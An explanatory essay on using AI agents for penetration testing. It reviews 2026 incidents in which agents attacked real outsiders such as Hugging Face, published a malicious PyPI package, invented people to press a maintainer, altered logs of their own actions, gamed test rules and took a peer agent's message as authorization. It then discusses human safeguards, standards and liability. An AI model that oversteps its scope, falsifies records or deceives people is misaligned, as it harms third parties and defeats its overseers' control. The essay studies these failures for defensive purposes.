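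The closest example involved two of OpenAI's agents. One was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, writing that its task covered the target program and not Hugging Face. The other then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had set up. The first agent wrote that authorization had arrived, and continued.

The second agent had no more authority to permit the attack than the first. The first agent relied on a fellow tester, whereas DeMercurio and Wynn relied on three people who worked for the client. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One of its researchers noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings, which may explain why an agent could treat a peer's message as an order.

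### Unclear text

In its test prompt, Anthropic clearly told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the model did have access. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed it until July, although the earliest break-in was in April. The first lesson in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is to document each test's set-up and agree on it with the customer. Iowa's court officials and Coalfire had made the same kind of mistake when each assumed that the other shared its understanding, which nobody had written down.

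The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Anthropic reports that its prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Irregular reports that, in the test that caused most of the trouble, the instructions named a fictional company and gave its internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because telling an agent where a target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Marsh Lane's first scope left the same gap for its booking page.

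Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. AISI's test gives some reason to doubt this. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, yet agents running on Claude Mythos 5, one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, still targeted outsiders.

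However, AISI's prompt did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, which AISI had opened so that they could download tools. AISI lists this among the causes and says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions. A human tester would not need to be told not to deceive strangers, since anything the client hasn't put in scope is out of scope. Only running the same test with and without that instruction could show whether it would have stopped the agents.

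In a number of runs, a second fault in AISI's prompts led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without leaving the scope. This explains some of the cases where it did so, but in other runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and left the scope anyway.

### Wrong target

Irregular had invented a company for a test in which the model helps a malicious employee steal data. Irregular normally checks that invented names don't belong to real businesses, but it missed a little-known website with a matching domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real website on the internet and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI's model also broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target.

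The damage required two human errors, both made before the agents acted. The agents had an internet connection, and the name belonged to someone outside the test. Without the connection, the agents could not have reached the name's owner. If nobody had owned the name, they would have had no obvious outsider to attack, though an agent with an open connection may look for one.

Internet standards reserve names that end in ".example", such as those of Marsh Lane Clinics, so that no one can register them. Irregular could have used one, but its fiction would have been less convincing. It plans instead to check its invented names again before each run, because people keep registering new domains.

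The errors in the set-up explain how the attack began, but not why it continued. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four. Anthropic calls the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning the model failing to act as its developers intend. That seems right for the start of the attacks, but much less convincing for what the model did in these four runs after it recognised that the systems belonged to a real company.

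In a separate test, an unreleased research model also failed to reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting. A client would want a human tester to stop then too, but a human should have checked who owned the machine before breaking into it.

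Anthropic says the difference between the models is consistent with newer ones behaving better, but warns against concluding much from three separate incidents. The warning is justified because the research model appears in only one run and had different evidence than Opus 4.7 did.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Human testing companies seem to have published nothing comparable. The rate is low partly because most agents found the practice target and never encountered a third party's system. What an agent does after going out of scope matters more to a client, and six runs are far too few to measure that. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, so without the review these cases would probably have gone undiscovered.

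### Connected system

#### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

In a test involving a fictional company, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the real PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The company's instructions told new developers to install a package that did not exist there, so the agent published one under that name and expected the company's machines to install it. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One was a malware scanner at a security company. The agent's code collected the security company's credentials, and the agent used them to get further into that company's systems.

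Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof. It never reconsidered, and when strangers' scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

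The earlier false statement about the internet made this conclusion easier to reach. Even so, Anthropic thinks the model went further to publish the package than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

Code White also used a public registry when it published its npm packages in 2022, but its targets had hired the firm. The agent that used PyPI in 2026 had no consenting target. Its package was public for about an hour, while Code White's were public for weeks, but it did more harm. A security company lost working credentials to it, whereas published accounts of the 2022 case describe security companies losing time on the packages. The agent's package also evidently did not check whether it was running on the intended company's machines.

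#### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which had not been given open internet access, got out through a software server that the company ran inside its own network. They then used a cloud application belonging to another company's customer as a base. On 10 July one agent found and shared Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. A human tester who finds a supplier's key on a clinic laptop faces the same choice of whether to use it. The agents used the credentials, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. As in the case of the gas utility whose testers strayed from the office network, they went through connections that the people in charge had not considered part of the test.

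Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study the records on its premises but could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment for the work.

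Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models may not even have considered the work cheating. The agents that joined did so because they thought the attack would help the group find a way to cheat on the tasks, and because they tended to help their peers. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised, but that it served the goal. Others refused, including one that wrote that what was happening on the board was clearly unethical. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined.

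OpenAI's staff had made the first mistakes. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. The people who led the response to an outage on 4 July did not know what those signs meant. They rebuilt the server, which also wiped the board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

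In Irregular's case, Anthropic's models used a way out that someone had left open, after they had been told in the prompt that there was none. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to get out, and they expressed doubt in their reasoning. The staff's errors made the attack possible, but the agents chose to carry it out.

#### Outsiders as a way into the target

In the human cases, testers usually stray from the client's systems into those of a partner or supplier. AISI's agents went to outsiders deliberately, as a way to get back into the simulated network. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI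 has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI identified no such action in the 44 runs of the other five models. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent of one another. That agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and later agents found and used them. Sol likewise reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

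AISI calls its evidence mixed on whether the agents recognised that these people were real. Inventing identities and covering tracks doesn't prove that they did, because a model that believed the whole internet was simulated could do the same while playing an attacker. AISI is clearer about the causes, saying that it had kept internet access open by default and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

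AISI has also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, with simulated maintainers in place of real ones. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on them, meaning attacks that reach victims through software supplied by others. No real person was targeted, so the result is evidence of how a model may behave but not another incident.

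### Forbidden action

Every ExploitGym agent had a permitted target and a rule about method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only one specified flaw in the program and that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get round it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything, then looked for ways to make the result appear legitimate.

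Some agents altered the record of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents in the researchers' data showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contain altered entries. The researchers noticed only small trials, but they could not rule out subtler alterations. The disputes over Iowa, Instagram and Kraken were about what the rules allowed, and nobody alleged that a tester had falsified a log.

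The tasks encouraged this behavior. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Both figures could be right if models sometimes got the flag by another route, since OpenAI's scoring did not check the method.

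A hired tester who can't get in says so in the report, and the client learns that the system withstood the attempt. The agents, however, rarely gave up, and those allowed the most reasoning did most of the damage. Their efforts gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

Agents also take forbidden actions in simulations of ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks and counted the actions that its monitoring rated as higher-severity misbehaviour. Socket reports 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly six and 13 per 10,000 tasks. In one case Astra changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system, and in another it used a login it had come across to read colleagues' messages. A penetration tester who did the same would be breaking the usual limits on how deep a test may go.

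In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI concludes that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket points out that such results do not establish that Astra will do so in every environment, and the model's attempted attacks on AISI's simulated maintainers give reason for caution. A model doing office programming has little reason to attack an outsider, while one with orders to break into a network, and no filter to stop it, has a strong reason. AISI's tests are therefore the closer match for anyone hiring an AI agent as a penetration tester. OpenAI also sells the model, and it acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its figures show.

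### Test mistaken for an attack

Hugging Face's defenders were right to take OpenAI's agents for intruders, because nobody had agreed to the intrusion. They locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

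That week Hugging Face, like the Democratic National Committee in 2018, faced a suspicious event and had no one to ask whether it came from a test. Unlike in the 2018 case, the testers' own organisation could not have answered, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were in Hugging Face's systems. Code White, by contrast, knew which packages its intern had published.

The outsiders in AISI's incident were also right to be suspicious. The maintainer treated the code as an attack, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. There may well have been false alarms over permitted AI tests, but an organisation that resolved one within an hour would have little reason to publish it.

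The reverse mistake, taking a real system for part of a test, does appear in the incidents. Human penetration testers can hardly make it, because they know they are working on live systems. Evaluators create the risk when they build fictional companies that look real, because, as Anthropic points out, an agent then can't conclude that a target is real from how realistic it looks. Mythos 5 explained away the date, the registry and the strangers' scanners as parts of the exercise. In two runs, Opus 4.7 recognised a company as real but then decided that it must belong to the exercise. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, does not establish how far its agents recognised that they were acting against real people.

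The same habit could matter in a commercial test, where the systems are real. A model that has encountered hundreds of invented hospitals might treat Marsh Lane's records server as another invented one. No published incident shows this happening with a client's systems. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if the prompt had truthfully said it had internet access.

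## Which human safeguards still work when the tester is an AI agent?

The safeguards that consist of paperwork and organisation still work with an AI agent if someone builds them into programs that the agent can't override. These are proof that the client owns the target, the exclusion list, the contact numbers, the activity log, and a control team that can stop the test. Other safeguards depend on the human tester, who uses professional judgement, fears prosecution, may notice that a building looks wrong and can phone the client. Most of these need replacing.

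### Professionals and agents on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes an experiment by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI. Ten professional testers and several AI agents attacked the same targets, the computer science networks of a large university. The networks were in daily use and had about 8,000 machines, by the researchers' count. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work.

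The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. It uses commercial language models. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, up to eight at a time in these runs, and a separate step checks whether each reported flaw is in scope and tries to reproduce it.

The researchers scored every finding for technical difficulty and severity. The best professional scored 111.4. Using a mixture of models, ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. With GPT-5 alone, it came seventh with 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but $18 was the cost of the GPT-5 version. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

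People and agents received the same address ranges, but the instructions around them differed:

| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Is the network real? | The instructions said so outright | The prompt implied it, for instance by mentioning normal network usage |
| Questions | A video call beforehand and a contact at the university | No contact in the prompt |
| Risky actions | Ask for explicit permission if harm is likelier than benefit | Avoid disruptive exploits; report them without triggering them |
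| Found something outside the ranges | Stay within scope | Do not access or test it |

While an agent worked, a computer science student from the research team watched its actions live. The university's IT department had trained these students, who could end the agent's program, shut down the machine it ran on, or cut that machine's network connection. A member of the IT department also watched the network's logs. The researchers counted any contact with an unlisted system, including those of suppliers and cloud providers, as out of scope, and saw none by people or agents.

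This is weak evidence that agents stay in scope without supervision. Only five agent runs in the main comparison produced findings. Even if agents strayed in 45% of such runs, all five would stay in scope about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The agents also had plenty to attack inside the ranges, whereas several agents in the 2026 incidents left their scope after failing to reach or solve their target. The models dated from 2025 and were less capable than the ones in those incidents. The IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the study did not test deconfliction.

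### Turning the paperwork into barriers

Proof of ownership works almost the same way with an AI agent, because people check it before the test starts. But it matters more, since an agent may be less likely than a person to stop at an address that shouldn't be on the list. If an agent finds a new name under the wildcard domain of the fictional Marsh Lane Clinics, a program can look up the address and its registered owner before the agent sends anything there. If the register lists only a cloud company, a person still has to find out who uses the machine.

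An exclusion list is less reliable if it exists only in the agent's prompt. The ARTEMIS agent regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's working text and resumes from the summary. It also writes new instructions for each sub-agent. An exclusion, such as a line about the payroll server, could be lost at either step. A filter outside the agent that blocks traffic to every address not on the permitted list would still apply.

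The filter enforces whatever list it receives, including any mistakes. The ARTEMIS paper mentions 12 address ranges but lists only 11. A person might ask about the missing range, but a filter would block it. The 11 listed ranges contain 7,712 addresses, so the 8,000 "machines" are probably addresses, some of them unused.

Filters on the agent's outgoing traffic can't stop every out-of-scope connection, although the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends them "to make it impossible for the AI to go out-of-scope". Suppose Marsh Lane's agent takes over the IT technician's laptop and uses it to log in to the booking supplier. Only permitted traffic between the agent's machine and the laptop passes through the filter, because the forbidden connection starts from the laptop, inside the clinic. To stop it, the clinic would have to filter the laptop's traffic too, or the testing firm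 would need a program that inspects each command before the agent sends it.

The contact list needs a new way to verify who is speaking. A human tester can recognize the client's contact by voice or call back on a listed number. An agent reads text, which may come from a web page it is attacking or from another agent, as when one of OpenAI's agents took a peer's "GO" for permission. Approvals should therefore go to the filter, not the agent. The clinic's chief information officer would log in and add an address to the permitted list, and until he did, the address would stay blocked whatever the agent had read.

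Logs are easier to keep for an agent than for a person. The ARTEMIS researchers recorded the professionals' work by filming their screens, saving their commands and network connections every two seconds, and asking them to type notes on their reasons. An agent's commands and reasoning are already text. When Marsh Lane's analyst reports a login at 21:52, a program could find the matching command in about a second. But the log has to be stored where the agent can't change it, since some of OpenAI's agents altered the records of their own actions.

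A control team can still stop the test if it can cut the agent's connection itself, without going through the testers. An agent may do a great deal while the IT manager is phoning the testers' team leader. It also works at night, so someone at the clinic who can cut the connection has to be awake then.

### What has to replace the tester's judgement

The instruction that professionals ask before a risky action assumes they can tell when harm is likely. AI developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, but a client can't rely on those refusals to keep a test within its permission. In the study, two agent programs, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to test the university, although it had agreed to the test. ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals. The researchers attribute the difference to the prompts and the software around the models, so the refusals evidently depended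 on how the task was presented and not on whether the owner had consented.

The agents also misread what they saw. ARTEMIS took a server's success code to mean that it had logged in with a default password, and reported the login, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A professional looking at the page would have known at once. An agent that makes this kind of mistake can also misjudge whose machine it is in.

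Limits that a program can check, such as a maximum number of login attempts or a ban on deleting data, have to replace some human judgement, and people have to supply the rest. "The AI guard rail is me," said a participant at a February 2026 roundtable in Abu Dhabi held by CREST, an international body that accredits security companies. Human oversight works when an agent suggests one step and a person carries it out, but it is much harder when one person has to follow eight sub-agents.

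Fear of prosecution doesn't restrain an AI agent, because nobody can arrest it. The person who starts the agent can still face charges, so a named person should approve each run. That person's fear helps only if they can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

People were never very dependable at noticing that something looked wrong. Jayson Street walked into the wrong bank in Beirut without reading its name. Agents often notice such clues. Several in the 2026 incidents wrote that their target was real or out of scope, but most of them carried on. A safeguard for agents therefore has to act on these clues without the agent's cooperation. Marsh Lane could put a code on every website in scope, and the firm's software could block any site without the code. This wouldn't work for a network of old devices that can't hold a code. The prompt should also state plainly that the systems are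 real, as the professionals' instructions did.

The most important safeguard to replace is the tester's phone call to the client. The ARTEMIS paper treats an agent's habit of checking back with its user as a limitation because it interrupts long tasks. When a model declares that it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work and starts a new session. This helps it find more flaws but removes pauses in which a person might check what it is doing.

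The software can force a pause at events the client chooses. If the Marsh Lane agent finds the supplier's key on the laptop, a separate program could store the key and release it only for machines on the permitted list. The agent would also stop when it reached a new network or a step that can't be undone, and continue only if someone approved. The client has to choose few enough events that its staff read each request, because someone who gets 200 in a night will start approving them unread.

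### Would an agent keep to scope better than a person?

There is a good case that an AI agent would be more reliable than a human tester. An agent doesn't get tired, need breaks or get emotionally invested, and a limit written as a program applies the same way at any hour. Agents also don't leave things half done the way people do. In a study that compared the agent ARTEMIS with human professionals, one professional noticed a vulnerable directory server, meant to come back to it and never did, while ARTEMIS started attacking the same kind of server immediately.

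A testing firm can also rehearse an agent's behaviour, which it can't do with people. At the cheaper version's price, 100 ten-hour runs on a copy of the client's network would cost about $18,000. The firm could put a tempting out-of-scope server in the copy and count how often the agent attacked it. A good record in rehearsal would be less reassuring than the same record on live systems, because an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is in a rehearsal.

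Agents' speed makes it easier for them to go out of scope. Human testers use equally fast scanners, but they usually decide themselves what to do with the results, and they often use the time before an attack to look up who owns the machine. When ARTEMIS found something interesting in a scan, it immediately launched a sub-agent to probe it.

An agent can also do harm by reading its instructions literally. A professional told to leave the payroll server alone will probably leave its backup alone too, but an agent may treat the backup as permitted because nobody listed it. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where its models could look for their target, and some of the models looked on the internet.

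The evidence on how persistent agents are is mixed. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve, but in the university study one agent stopped after less than 20 minutes and others stopped after just under two hours. Persistence depends on the model and the software around it, so a firm can choose an agent that gives up sooner, but it will be tempted to choose a more persistent one because that agent finds more flaws.

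Agents seem likely to be better than people at obeying limits that software can check, and worse at handling situations the limits don't cover. A test of a few listed websites suits them much better than a red team exercise with the whole company in scope. Agents may also be more likely than people to repeat the same mistake across tests, since a popular model that misreads a common phrase in a scope document may misread it for hundreds of clients.

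### What the rules required by late 2026

The most detailed rules come from OWASP, a web security non-profit. Its Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard, dated April 2026, has 173 requirements in three tiers, and the lowest tier includes several of the replacements above. A platform must check the scope before each action, enforce a list of permitted actions from outside the model, have a kill switch, and refer the matter to a person when the scope is unclear. A person must also decide whether to take any irreversible action.

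The OWASP standard doesn't seem to require human approval of every new target. It describes four levels of autonomy and makes advance approval mandatory for the lower two. For the most autonomous platforms, it includes an item on adjusting the scope and discovering targets dynamically, which suggests that OWASP expects some agents to do this themselves. Controls on lateral movement, passwords and keeping the log away from the agent begin only at the middle tier, so a platform could meet all 72 requirements of the lowest tier without them.

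Companies may assess themselves against the standard, and nobody certifies the result. OWASP still classes the project, which is at version 0.1.0, as an "incubator". Astra, a security company, notes that the standard doesn't cover bug bounty programmes or red teams led by people. A client can make the standard binding by writing its requirement numbers into a contract.

CREST's rules are less specific but have more force. Its nine principles, last updated on 22 May 2026, require competent staff to oversee autonomous activity, intervene where needed and keep it within the client's agreed scope. They do not mention approving each new target. On 28 July, Simpson (2026) announced an accreditation for companies that use AI in penetration tests, which adds an annex on such tests to CREST's standard. The annex may be stricter than the principles. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to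 Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the accreditation is optional but falls under CREST's complaints and disciplinary process, so a client can complain to CREST if an accredited tester lets an agent go out of scope.

Few companies had the accreditation by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten, while 69% of testing providers already used AI, according to Simpson (2026). Not all of those providers let AI carry out attacks. CREST's March research, which Simpson summarised, found that they used AI mainly for reconnaissance, analysis and reports, and relied on people for the riskier stages. In September, CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* still listed its requirements for AI in threat-led tests, the kind that regulators use for banks, as "coming soon".

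HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, calls AI agents that look for flaws "hackbots". Its *Welcome, Hackbots* requires them to follow each programme's published policy and says they may not work fully autonomously "yet". Many policies were written before such agents existed. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the makers of an AI testing tool, interprets HackerOne's code of conduct to mean that AI testing isn't permitted just because a policy doesn't mention it. That is the safe reading, since a policy's silence didn't help Wesley Wineberg at Instagram either.

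HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* suggests that programmes restricting "automated testing" rephrase the rule to let agents in, and judge the quality of their findings instead. This makes sense for weeding out bad reports, but a ban on automated testing may also protect a fragile server from an outage, which judging the findings afterwards doesn't do. Programmes that rephrase the rule should still limit the rate of requests.

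Since the summer of 2026, HackerOne has required researchers to prove their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, according to its *Navigating the AI Wave*. The company introduced the check to cope with a flood of AI-driven reports, but it also makes an agent's findings traceable to a person. GitHub's *Raising the bar* similarly requires people who submit to its own programme to validate their results, whatever tool produced them.

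Some government rules apply to AI agents without naming them. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* calls for a British testing company to have a defined person accountable for the technical oversight of each test, and it would make little sense for that duty to lapse when a model runs the commands. The European standards for bank tests require kill switches tied to scope and date, which are at least as useful for an agent as for a person. Neither rule settles whether someone must approve each new machine before an agent attacks it.

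### Who answers for the agent?

An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so the blame for an out-of-scope attack falls on the client, the testing firm or the model's developer. Suppose Marsh Lane hires a firm whose agent breaks into the booking supplier's server and copies other clinics' appointments. Who is to blame should depend mainly on how the agent got there.

If the clinic listed the supplier's address as its own, the clinic made the first mistake, and the contract may require it to cover the firm's costs. The supplier could still bring a claim against the firm, which would have a weak defence if it had skipped a simple ownership check.

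If the address was never in scope, the firm bears the most responsibility, because it chose the agent, wrote the prompt, set up the filter and decided how closely to watch. It could hardly argue that the agent acted on its own when it had the means to contain it. A firm is normally responsible for a scanner that hits the wrong network, and an agent's ability to choose its targets calls for more care.

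Criminal charges would be harder to bring. The British offence of unauthorised access requires knowledge that the access was unauthorised, and an employee who started an agent with a correct scope may not know where it went. But the offence of impairing a computer also covers recklessness. After the incidents of 2026, someone who ran an agent with no filter and nobody watching would find it harder to claim that the risk was unforeseeable. How a court would apply either offence to an agent's choices is uncertain.

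The developer's share of responsibility is the hardest to establish. The developer may know from its own tests that the model tends to leave its scope. If it hid this from the firm, the firm would have a strong complaint, though developers' terms commonly make customers responsible for how they use a model and limit what they can claim. The software between the model and the target makes responsibility even harder to assign. The same models that refused the university test under Claude Code and MAPTA carried it out under ARTEMIS, so a developer could reasonably argue that whoever built ARTEMIS had removed a safeguard.

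A client that hires a testing firm can settle much of how to divide the blame in advance. The incidents of 2026 don't show how to divide it, because those tests had no commercial client. The Cloud Security Alliance advises that the master agreement and the insurance explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions. A policy written for human testers may cover an employee's mistake but leave it unclear whether an agent's decision counts as one. Before the test, Marsh Lane should ask to see the liability clause and ask for the name of the person at the firm who will watch the agent and can stop it.
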